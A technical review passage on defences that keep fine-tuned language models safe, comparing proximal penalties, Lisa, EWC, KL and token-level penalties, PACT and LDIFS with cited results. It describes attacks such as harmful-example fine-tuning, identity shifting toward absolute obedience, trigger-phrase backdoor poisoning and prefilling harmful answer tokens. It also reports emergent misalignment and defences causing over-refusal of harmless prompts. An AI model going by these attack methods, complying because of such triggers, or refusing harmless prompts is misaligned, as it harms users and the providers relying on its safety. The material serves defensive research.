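| Update (x, y) | Length | Safety loss, x² coefficient 50 | Safety loss, x² coefficient 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
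| (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 8 | 0.8 |
| (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the original coefficient, a move of 0.2 along x is unsafe and a move of 0.9 along y is safe, so a small update isn't necessarily safer than a large one. Flattening the loss in x makes the move of 0.2 safe, but a move of 0.4 still exceeds the limit. Moving only along y avoids the sharp direction, but the model is still unsafe by y = 2, whether or not the loss is flattened in x.

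Guaranteeing a limit on the rise in safety loss requires both the length of the update and the flatness of the starting point, so a provider who reports only one has not given enough information. If λ is the largest curvature in any direction, the quadratic approximation puts the rise at no more than ½λ times the squared length of the update. In the example, λ is 100, which gives the safe radius of 0.1. Similarly, Guo and colleagues say that how much refusals change depends on both how sharp the leading directions are and how far training moves along them.

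The width of a region also depends on direction. Lowering the coefficient of y² from 0.5 to 0.05 would more than triple the area of the ellipse, but the largest safe ball would still have radius 0.1. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues had a similar problem. As their search continued, the certified boxes kept growing, but mostly in weights that had little effect on the output. The boxes that left the most room for learning the next task appeared early.

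Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 than in the 7-billion one, and Chen and colleagues found that the basin of Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice the size of the 7B model's. Chen and colleagues infer that larger models are more robust to fine-tuning, which may be true for benign jobs that resemble the original training. But both comparisons used random directions, so they don't show that larger models are any safer along the sharpest direction, which is where fine-tuning on harmful data is likely to move the weights.

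A safe direction also has to stay safe for the whole fine-tuning job. Springer and colleagues argue that training can begin with almost no movement in the sensitive directions and then turn toward them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. In the example, a customer's first step might change only y, while later steps change x as well. A provider who checked the direction only at the start would miss this. Holding x at 0 at every step would prevent it, provided the provider had identified x correctly.

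## Penalties on the distance the weights move

The simplest approximation of the aligned region is a ball around the aligned model's weights, w0, and the simplest way to keep training inside it is to penalize distance from w0. The provider adds a proximal term, ½ρ‖w − w0‖², to the customer's loss, where w is the current weights and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The provider needs no safety data, only a stored copy of w0.

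### What a proximal term does

Suppose the model has one weight and the customer's loss is ½a(w − w*)², where w* is the ideal weight for the customer's task and a is the curvature of the loss. With the proximal term, training minimizes

½a(w − w*)² + ½ρ(w − w0)²

The derivative is a(w − w*) + ρ(w − w0), which equals zero at

w = (aw* + ρw0) / (a + ρ)

So training stops at an average of the customer's ideal weight and the aligned one, with a and ρ as the shares. With a = 1, w0 = 0 and w* = 4:

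| ρ | Final weight | Task loss | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 44% |
| No training | 0 | 8 | 0% |

At ρ = 1 the weight moves half the distance, but the customer still gets three quarters of the improvement because the loss falls fastest at the start. If the safety loss is also quadratic and lowest at w0, moving half the distance does only a quarter of the damage. The basic case for a proximal term is that it stops the weight before the last part of the move, which does most of the damage and adds relatively little improvement.

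A given ρ doesn't correspond to a given distance, though. If the customer's ideal weight were 40 instead of 4, ρ = 3 would let the weight travel to 10. There is a general limit for any loss that can't go below zero. Staying at w0 would cost L(w0), so the best penalized solution can't cost more than that, and therefore

‖w − w0‖ ≤ √(2L(w0)/ρ)

An aligned model gives harmful answers very little probability, so its starting loss L(w0) is high on a file full of them. The limit on distance is therefore looser for harmful files, which are the ones that most concern the provider. A provider that wants the same maximum distance r for every customer can measure L(w0) on the uploaded file and set ρ to 2L(w0)/r².

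When there are many weights and the loss treats each one separately, weight i moves a fraction aᵢ/(aᵢ + ρ) of the distance to its ideal value. The penalty therefore holds back most the weights that matter least to the customer's task, regardless of whether safety depends on them.

### Lisa

Huang and colleagues combined a proximal term with safety data in Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment". Let f be the loss on the provider's safety examples and h the loss on the customer's file. Each cycle has two stages:

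1. Starting from the checkpoint w_t, train for K1 steps on safety data to lower f(w) + ½ρ‖w − w_t‖². Save the result as w̃.
2. Starting from w̃, train for K2 steps on customer data to lower h(w) + ½ρ‖w − w̃‖². Save the result as w_{t+1} and begin the next cycle from there.

The default is 100 safety steps, 900 customer steps and ρ = 1.

They first tried the alternation without the proximal term. On Llama-2-7B, with the SST2 sentiment file and 10% harmful data, they varied how they split every 1,000 steps:

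| Safety steps | Customer steps | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 34.0 |
| 900 | 100 | 37.3 |
| 700 | 300 | 42.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 46.0 |
| 300 | 700 | 46.4 |
| 100 | 900 | 48.4 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 51.6 |

The model in the first row was not trained on the customer's data, so its score of 34.0 is roughly what a defence is meant to preserve. Safety steps use computation without teaching the customer's task, so a provider would like to take few of them. But when 100 of every 1,000 steps were safety steps, alternation recovered only 3.2 of the 17.6 points.

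Huang and colleagues blame "excess drift", meaning that the weights move too far from the last checkpoint before the next switch. The run with 900 safety steps drifted least and kept the lowest loss on safety data. That doesn't establish the cause, since it also had nine times as many safety steps as the run with 100. A better test holds the split at 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps and changes only ρ:

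| ρ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 49.0 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 40.9 | 37.1 | 36.3 |
| Task accuracy | 95.4 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 95.9 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 94.5 |

Raising ρ from 0 to 10 lowered the harmful score by 12.7 points and accuracy by about one point, so the proximal term helps, at least on this task.

#### The anchor moves

Lisa penalizes distance from the last checkpoint rather than from the aligned model's weights, w0, so the penalty alone doesn't limit how far the model ends up from w0. The reference point resets at every switch, as it would over a series of separate jobs.

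In the one-weight example above, the customer loss is ½(w − 4)². If the safety loss is ½w², which is lowest at the aligned weight of 0, the sum of the two is lowest at 2. If the provider solves each stage fully with no penalty, the weight swings between 0 and 4, ending each customer stage at 4. With ρ = 3, the swings eventually narrow to between 1.71 and 2.29. A larger ρ brings both ends closer to 2 rather than the aligned weight of 0. If the loss on the safety examples did not depend on this weight, the safety stages would not pull it back, and with ρ = 3 the customer stages would move it from 0 to 1, then 1.75, then 2.31, and on toward 4.

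In the long run, the safety data determine where the weights end up under Lisa, while the proximal term keeps each stage from undoing the other's changes. A very large ρ keeps the model near w0 over a limited number of cycles, but only because each cycle moves the weights very little.

The convergence theorem fits this reading. It requires ρ > L, where L is a smoothness constant: the gradient of either loss changes by at most L times the distance moved. Under that condition each stage has a single minimum, and the quantity

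f(w̃) + h(w) + ½ρ‖w̃ − w‖²

falls every cycle by at least ½(ρ − L) times the sum of the squared distances that the two checkpoints moved. Because the losses can't fall forever, the movement dies out, and ∇f(w̃) + ∇h(w) tends to zero. The speed depends on the shape of the losses near the end point.

The proof assumes that training solves each stage exactly, but 100 or 900 steps will not do that. Nobody knows L for a large language model, so a provider can't check whether ρ = 1 is large enough. At the end point, the two gradients cancel, but each is taken at a different set of weights, so neither set need be a stationary point of the combined loss, although Huang and colleagues describe the end point as one. In the example, where L is 1 and ρ is 3, the gradients cancel exactly at weights of 1.71 and 2.29, neither of which minimizes the combined loss. The theorem also puts no limit on the harmful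 score or on the distance from w0.

#### Results and costs

The main experiment compares Lisa with three alternatives: mixing safety examples into the customer's file, alternation alone, and the proximal term alone. The last has no safety steps, and its penalty holds the model near its starting point. The numbers are harmful scores on SST2, except in the bottom row, which gives mean accuracy over five harmful ratios, including 0.2.

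| Harmful ratio p | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety data mixed in | Alternation only | Lisa | Proximal term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 31.4 |
| 0.05 | 49.1 | 42.0 | 46.0 | 36.6 | 31.6 |
| 0.1 | 51.6 | 43.9 | 49.0 | 40.2 | 32.3 |
| 0.3 | 53.6 | 49.3 | 50.6 | 43.6 | 34.1 |
| Mean task accuracy | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 87.0 |

If 34.0 is the floor, Lisa prevents about two thirds of the damage at p = 0.1 and about half at p = 0.3. The proximal term alone is safer at every ratio, but it lowers accuracy on an easy task by eight points. With the proximal term alone, customer training did not improve the model's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 4.2% of them, compared with 4.3% without customer training.

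Lisa also lowers accuracy more on mathematics than on sentiment. Llama-2-7B solved 22.1% of the mathematics problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but with Lisa it solved 17.9% in one experiment and 14.3% in another. Mistral-7B, however, improved from 24.3% to 28.0% with Lisa. Across three models, Lisa lowered the mean harmful score on mathematics from 51.0 to 36.2 and the mean accuracy from 17.7% to 16.1%.

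Lisa also combines well with other defences. Filtering the file before using Lisa gave a mean harmful score of 34.2, against 39.1 for filtering alone. Using Lisa on a model aligned with Vaccine gave 32.9, against 39.6 on an ordinary aligned model.

Each step takes slightly more time and memory. A thousand steps took 125.1 seconds instead of 115.5, and memory rose from 48.0 to 51.1 gigabytes, mostly to store the checkpoint. Huang and colleagues tested only models aligned by supervised training, so they couldn't say whether Lisa would protect a model aligned by RLHF.

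### Weighting each parameter by its importance

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) replaces the single ρ with a separate strength for each weight. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, designed it for networks that learn one task after another and tend to lose the earlier ones. For customer fine-tuning, the objective becomes

L(w) + Σᵢ ½λFᵢ(wᵢ − w0,ᵢ)²

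Fᵢ is the estimated importance of weight i to safety. To compute it, the provider runs the aligned model on safety prompts, takes the derivative of each answer's log-probability with respect to weight i, squares it and averages the squares over the answers. The averages for all the weights form the diagonal of the Fisher matrix described earlier, and the provider needs to compute them only once for each aligned model.

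The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Learning the first task makes some settings of the weights more plausible than others, and training on the second task should use that distribution as its prior. The exact distribution is too hard to compute, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve around w0 that is narrow for important weights and wide for the rest. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which gives the penalty.

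In the one-weight derivation, λFᵢ replaces ρ. A weight with no importance can reach the customer's ideal value, while a very important one hardly moves. In the earlier two-weight example, the same λ would penalize a change in x a hundred times as heavily as an equal change in y.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. An equal penalty on all weights protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned both. On sequences of ten Atari games, a network without EWC never learned to play more than one. A network with EWC learned several, though it scored lower than ten separate networks would have.

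Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked the importance estimates by adding noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. But noise confined to weights estimated to be irrelevant, which should have done no damage, did as much as the noise that mostly spared the important weights. They conclude that the method is overconfident about which weights don't matter. For safety, this is worse than overestimating a weight's importance, because EWC leaves customer training free to move the weights it treats as unimportant.

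*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) later applied the same idea to LoRA. It splits the update into an alignment-critical part and a task-specific part, and uses the Fisher matrix to penalize the alignment-critical part most heavily in the sensitive directions.

The Lisa experiments include a baseline called EWC, which had a mean harmful score of 42.9 and a mean accuracy of 18.2% on SST2. The result is weak evidence about EWC itself, because Huang and colleagues describe the baseline as a plain penalty on ‖w − w0‖², with no importance weights. It is also hard to reconcile with their run using only the proximal term, which uses nearly the same idea but had a lower harmful score and an accuracy of 87.0%. A stronger penalty in the EWC baseline would explain its lower accuracy but not its higher harmful score.

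### How continual-learning methods compare

A better test of EWC comes from Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*. They treat safety training as the first task and the customer's job as the second, and try six methods from continual learning, the field that studies how networks can learn in sequence without forgetting:

- EWC is the only one of the six that penalizes distance in the weights.
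- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in the model's last hidden states on the customer's prompts.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores some safety prompts and penalizes changes in the model's raw output scores on them.
- A-GEM compares the customer gradient g with the gradient s on stored safety examples. If g·s is negative, a step along g would raise the safety loss, so A-GEM replaces g with g − (g·s/‖s‖²)s.
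- Refresh Learning replays stored safety examples and takes a small unlearning step before each update, to clear out unimportant detail.
- MagMax acts after training. For each weight, it compares the models before and after the customer's job and takes the value from whichever has moved further from the pretrained model.

Alssum and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it for three epochs with rank-8 LoRA on mathematics, sentiment or Python code. The methods that store safety examples had one safety example for every 20 customer examples. They averaged the attack success rate over three sets of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

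With clean customer data, the results were as follows (attack success rate / task score, both in percent):

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
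| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

EWC did worst on mathematics, where the model learned the task but gave unsafe answers to nearly half the harmful prompts. On code, it lost more than half the task score. The penalty looks too weak for the mathematics file and too strong for the code file, as one would expect if a single λ lets the weights move different distances for different customers. But there is only one EWC result per task, so either a poor choice of λ or a poor estimate of importance could explain these results.

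The three methods that store safety examples were much safer. It is hard to judge how much they reduced mathematics performance, because with 500 test problems each score has a sampling error of almost four points either way.

Alssum and colleagues then made 10% of the customer data harmful. They kept DER, A-GEM and LwF and added three existing defences: Lisa; SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the customer's file; and SafeLoRA, which projects the finished update. They dropped EWC, so these experiments don't show how well importance weights work with harmful data.

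| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 / 22.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 / 21.4 | 6.4 / 94.7 | 7.2 / 19.5 |
| Lisa | 1.8 / 20.0 | 6.6 / 95.1 | 1.2 / 17.1 |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4 / 23.0 | 72.4 / 94.7 | 35.5 / 18.3 |
| DER | 2.3 / 20.8 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 1.7 / 19.5 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 / 20.6 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 6.8 / 17.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.3 |

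Lisa looks far better here than in its own paper, where the harmful score on mathematics was 36.8 for the same pretrained model, but the two experiments used different alignment data, test prompts and judges. The model in the Lisa paper also already had a harmful score of 34 before any customer training.

In the LwF row, all three attack success rates and two of the three task scores are identical to those for clean data, so one row may repeat the other by mistake. When Alssum and colleagues raised the harmful ratio to 0.2 on mathematics, LwF's attack success rate rose to 55.6%, so the method may already be weaker at 0.1 than the table shows. At a ratio of 0.3, DER's rate was only 4.8% and Lisa's 7.1%.

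Some of this safety may come from refusing too much. After the poisoned mathematics job, Lisa's model refused 18.0% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, DER's refused 14.4%, and the ordinary fine-tuned model refused 1.3%. On code, Lisa's rate was 23.5%. Without a figure for the aligned model before the customer's job, it isn't clear whether the defences created these refusals or preserved them.

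Lisa and DER needed little safety data. Cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate on mathematics from 1.8% to 3.1% for Lisa and from 2.3% to 3.5% for DER. Results varied more with the choice of model. On Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was 19.5% with Lisa and 7.1% with DER. On Gemma-2B, Lisa reduced the rate to 0.6%, but the task score fell from 30.4% to 21.0%, while DER had a rate of 4.0% and a task score of 32.6%.

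### Staying close without a penalty

A provider can also limit how far the weights move by training with small steps and stopping early. Without early stopping, small steps only delay the movement. Suppose gradient descent on ½(w − 4)² starts at w = 0 and covers 1% of the remaining distance at each step. After 69 steps, w is about 2, where the proximal term with ρ = 1 would have stopped it. After 1,000 steps, it is almost 4.

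Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage that other researchers attribute to benign data. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and counted a reply to a harmful prompt as unsafe if it contained no refusal keyword. With the usual settings, 16.0% of replies to harmful prompts were unsafe. Adjusting the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches used for each update reduced this to 4.6% and raised the score for following instructions from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, another instruction dataset, the unsafe share fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

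The slower runs trained for more epochs, so the gain doesn't simply come from learning less. But finding good settings takes trial and error for each dataset, and a provider would have to fix or cap settings that a service like OpenAI's leaves to the customer. The experiments cover harmless instruction data and one small set that trains the model to be absolutely obedient, but not files with explicitly harmful answers.

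Kim and colleagues then propose averaging the weights during training, which removes the need for a search. Alongside the trained weights w_t, the provider keeps an exponential moving average:

v_t = ηv_{t−1} + (1 − η)w_t, starting from v_0 = w0

On Dolly, with η = 0.25, the attack success rate fell to 2.7% and the instruction score was 4.33. With η = 0.4, the rate fell to zero, but the score dropped to 3.29. The method also cut Qwen2.5-3B's rate from 63.5% to 3.1%. It did much less against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), where Qwen's rate fell only from 83.1% to 70.6%.

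The results are strong, but the formula as printed doesn't explain them. After t steps, the original weights make up a share ηᵗ of the average. With η = 0.25, that is about one millionth after ten steps, and one pass over Dolly takes hundreds, so the average would stay very close to the latest trained weights. The implementation may mix the original weights back in more strongly than the formula implies. The paper also gives η as 0.1 in the description of the experiments but as 0.25 in the comparison of different values. A provider should reproduce the effect before relying on it.

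Kim and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 3.7% after fine-tuning with LoRA, compared with 16.0% after full fine-tuning. They attribute the lower rate to a limit on the size of the update. LoRA doesn't guarantee such a limit, but it may well have moved the weights less in these runs.

### Equal distances, unequal harm

Kim and colleagues found that, across their runs, models further from the original weights tended to have higher attack success rates. Penalizing squared distance directly hardly lowered the rate, even though the penalty was strong enough to hurt performance on the customer's task. On Dolly, the attack success rate fell only from 16.0% to 14.4%, while the instruction score dropped from 4.46 to 3.81. On Alpaca, the rate stayed at 18.5% and the score fell from 4.98 to 4.13.

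A likely reason is that moves of equal length can do very different amounts of harm, as in the two-weight example. Springer and colleagues therefore argue that a provider can't allow the same distance in every direction. Yang and colleagues found that moving the weights along the line between an unaligned model and its aligned version preserved safety, while moving them at right angles to that line quickly degraded it. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses defences that keep the weights near the aligned model, and likewise finds, in theory, that the trade-off between safety and capability depends on how sensitive the loss landscape is around that model.

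Importance weights partly address this objection because they penalize movement most where it does the most harm. The penalty also applies at every step, so it discourages changes to a sensitive weight even if they begin late in training. But EWC rates each weight separately, and safety can depend on combinations of weights. Suppose the safety loss is 50(x + y)² for two weights x and y. Moving both by 0.1 raises the loss from 0 to 2, while moving x by 0.1 and y by −0.1 leaves it at 0. EWC gives both weights an importance of 100, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 1 for either move. That penalizes the first move too little and discourages the second even though it does no harm.

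The importances can also go out of date. Guo and colleagues found that safety training flattens the Fisher geometry of safety, and that benign fine-tuning then concentrates sharpness again in the feed-forward blocks of the late layers. Importances computed at w0 may therefore be too low for weights that come to matter during the job. The provider could recompute them during training, but it would need safety examples in every job. It could also use those examples directly, and in Alssum and colleagues' tests on clean data, every method that did so had an attack success rate as low as EWC's or lower on all three tasks.

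## Penalties on changes in outputs and internal features

The distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the models behave. In a LoRA adapter, for example, multiplying every entry of B by 10 and dividing every entry of A by 10 changes the trained weights a lot but leaves the product BA, and therefore the model's outputs, unchanged.

A tiny change in the weights can also have a large effect on the output. Suppose a model is choosing between two opening tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and gives the refusal token a probability of 0.95. The last layer scores each token by taking the dot product of a feature vector and that token's weights, and the refusal token's score is higher by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If the feature vector has length 30, moving the refusal token's weights a distance of 0.1 in the direction opposite to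 that vector lowers the token's score by 3, which makes the two tokens about equally likely.

A provider can therefore penalize changes in behaviour directly, either in the model's output probabilities or in the internal features that produce them.

### KL divergence as a penalty

For distributions P and Q over the next token v, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_v P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

It is zero when P and Q are identical. If P is the aligned model's choice above (0.95 and 0.05) and Q is the fine-tuned model's (0.50 and 0.50), then

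KL(P‖Q) = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.50) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.50) ≈ 0.49

The order matters. KL(Q‖P) is about 0.83, because it gives more weight to the compliant token, whose probability has risen tenfold.

To use this in training, the provider runs both models on the same text and adds λ times their KL divergence to the customer's loss. With LoRA, the provider doesn't need a second copy of the model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) get the aligned model's probabilities by running the model again with the adapter switched off (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*).

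If the customer's data always use the compliant token, minimizing the loss plus λ KL(P‖Q) gives the refusal a final probability of 0.95λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.09 for λ = 0.1, 0.48 for λ = 1 and 0.86 for λ = 9. This penalty averages the probabilities in the customer's data with the aligned model's, just as the proximal term averaged the customer's ideal weight with the aligned one.

### Protecting the first tokens of an answer

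Many refusals depend on the first few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI test set. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. This fell to 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they began Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

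Qi and colleagues trace this to safety training. People who write example refusals don't start by complying and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a compliant opening for the reward to penalize.

Harmful fine-tuning changes these opening tokens most, because their gradients are largest. Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Benign files can have a similar effect. The aligned model tends to open a helpful answer with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", so training on answers that start directly with a summary also produces large gradients at the opening tokens. Ten updates on dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate to 22.1%, and more than 600 raised it only to 25.5%.

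#### The token-weighted objective

Qi and colleagues replace the customer's usual loss with one that restrains each position t separately. For a prompt x and answer y, it is

−Σ_t (2/β_t) ln σ(β_t ln r_t), where r_t = π_w(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_w0(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_<t is the part of the answer before token t, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and r_t is how many times likelier the token has become since training began. The gradient for each token is the ordinary one multiplied by 2/(1 + r_t^β_t). Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which gives these multipliers:

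| Rise in the token's probability | Token 1 | Tokens 2–5 | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 100 times | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

Training thus starts at full strength and slows as the model moves away from its original probabilities, especially at tokens 2 to 5. A token that already has probability 0.9 can become at most 1.11 times as likely, so its multiplier never falls much below 0.9. The method therefore mainly slows training on response openings to which the aligned model assigns low probability. The provider doesn't need to know which examples are harmful.

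#### Three attacks and three benign tasks

Qi and colleagues tested the objective on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT with three attacks:

- Harmful examples: 100 harmful requests with compliant answers.
- Identity shifting: 100 examples that teach the model to be absolutely obedient.
- Backdoor poisoning: 100 harmful requests with refusals, plus 100 that contain a trigger phrase and have compliant answers.

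The benign tasks were summarizing dialogues, writing SQL queries, and solving GSM8K math problems. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to HEx-PHI prompts, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer received the highest rating. Each cell lists two percentages, the first after ordinary fine-tuning and the second after fine-tuning with the token-weighted objective.

| Customer's file | Llama-2 attack success | Llama-2 task score | Gemma attack success | Gemma task score |
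|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 → 4.6 | – | 81.6 → 1.9 | – |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 → 8.1 | – | 83.6 → 9.1 | – |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9 → 10.9 | – | 82.3 → 1.9 | – |
| Summaries | 23.4 → 3.2 | 51.7 → 50.1 | 2.0 → 2.4 | 51.5 → 51.9 |
| SQL | 15.4 → 3.2 | 99.1 → 98.5 | 2.8 → 2.4 | 99.2 → 98.6 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 → 2.0 | 41.7 → 37.4 | 2.9 → 1.7 | 63.3 → 63.6 |

The extra restraint on early tokens matters because using the same β at every position compromised either safety or accuracy. With β = 2 throughout, Llama-2's attack success rate after fine-tuning on the harmful examples was 0.5%, but the model solved only 2.1% of the mathematics problems. With β = 0.1 throughout, the attack success rate was 86.2%.

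The comparison in the table isn't quite even, because the token-weighted runs raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, while the ordinary runs started at the full rate. The warmup matters because the token-weighted objective restrains nothing until the probabilities have begun to move. Without warmup, identity shifting still succeeded 69.6% of the time on Llama-2 under that objective.

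Ordinary training with the same warmup had an attack success rate of 3.8% on summaries and 3.3% on SQL, almost as low as with the token-weighted objective. Warmup alone did nothing against the harmful examples, where the rate was 89.4%. The objective therefore made a large difference to the attacks, but warmup was nearly enough for these benign files. This fits Kim and colleagues' argument that poor training settings cause much of the damage from benign data.

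### Protecting selected tokens

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) choose which tokens to protect, instead of which positions. They take an aligned model's answers to harmful questions and compare the probabilities that the aligned and pretrained models give to every token in the vocabulary. The "safety tokens" are the 50 whose probability increases most, on average, from the pretrained model to the aligned one. They include "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma.

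Raising the scores of these tokens in the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the 50 tokens increased the rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%, so the model could still give most of its safe answers without them.

Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty over the 50 tokens at each position in the customer's answers, with more weight on the tokens that differ most between the two models. It also changes the reference distribution. When a training example is harmful, the aligned model's probabilities for the next token depend on the harmful answer so far, and they may no longer favour refusal. PACT therefore blends two sets of scores from the aligned model, one computed with the customer's prompt and one without it:

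z = (1 − c) z_with + c z_without

At the start of an answer, the formula keeps c between about 0.27 and 0.73, so the blend is close to even. Later, c decays toward zero.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on files of 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, followed by task accuracy:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Token-weighted objective | PACT |
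|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5 / 81.7 | 80.0 / 56.0 | 29.5 / 80.9 |
| SST2 sentiment | 95.0 / 95.9 | 45.5 / 92.3 | 20.5 / 92.8 |
| AG News topics | 95.0 / 89.9 | 45.5 / 89.3 | 13.5 / 89.1 |

The token-weighted objective did much worse here than in the tests by Qi and colleagues, perhaps partly because training was longer. These jobs took 7,500 updates, compared with at most 50 in the original harmful-examples attack, and the multiplier on a token's gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. The gap between the two defences also depends on the test prompts. On another set, StrongREJECT, they were close after the GSM8K job, at 10.9% and 9.3%.

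The small number of tokens contributes less to PACT's results than the paper's title suggests. On AG News, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary gave a HarmBench attack success rate of 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens reduced the rate to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens reduced it to 51.5%. Blending in the scores without the prompt then reduced the rate to 10.5%.

### LDIFS and distance between features

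Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, introduced LDIFS, short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space". It adds λ times the following quantity to the customer's loss:

d(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ_w(xᵢ) − Φ_w0(xᵢ)‖²

Φ_w(xᵢ) is a long list of the model's internal features for input xᵢ, taken from several layers. Preserving only the last layer's features did not work well.

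Researchers developed LDIFS, a penalty on changes in a model's internal features, for image models. In one experiment they trained CLIP, which links images with text, to read house numbers, then tested how well its features still distinguished the classes in other image collections. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the other collections by an average of 8.7 points. A penalty on weight distance reduced the drop to 2.1 points, and LDIFS reduced it to 0.3. Accuracy on house numbers stayed between 96.5% and 97.5%. In a similar experiment on satellite images, LDIFS let the weights move further than the weight penalty did, but kept the features closer to the originals.

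### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts behaviour as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it, both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the training subject, and a loss of ability doesn't explain it.

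A model with weakened refusals helps a user who asks for something harmful, while an emergently misaligned model may suggest harm to a user who asks an everyday question.

#### The defences compared

Kaczér and colleagues compared defences that a provider could add to a fine-tuning service:

- A KL penalty computed on the customer's data, with λ = 0.1.
- LDIFS on every fifth layer, with λ = 1.
- Persona vectors: the provider finds the direction that separates the model's internal activity under an "evil" system prompt from its activity under a helpful one. It adds that direction during training and removes it afterwards, so training has less reason to build the trait into the weights.
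- Inoculation prompting, which applies the same idea in words. During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
- Interleaving: the provider mixes in harmless instructions and answers equal to 5% of the customer's file. A refined version, Interleaving++, selects answers that deliberately misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

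The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA for one pass over 5,400 examples of insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They then asked the models 24 open-ended questions on general topics, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

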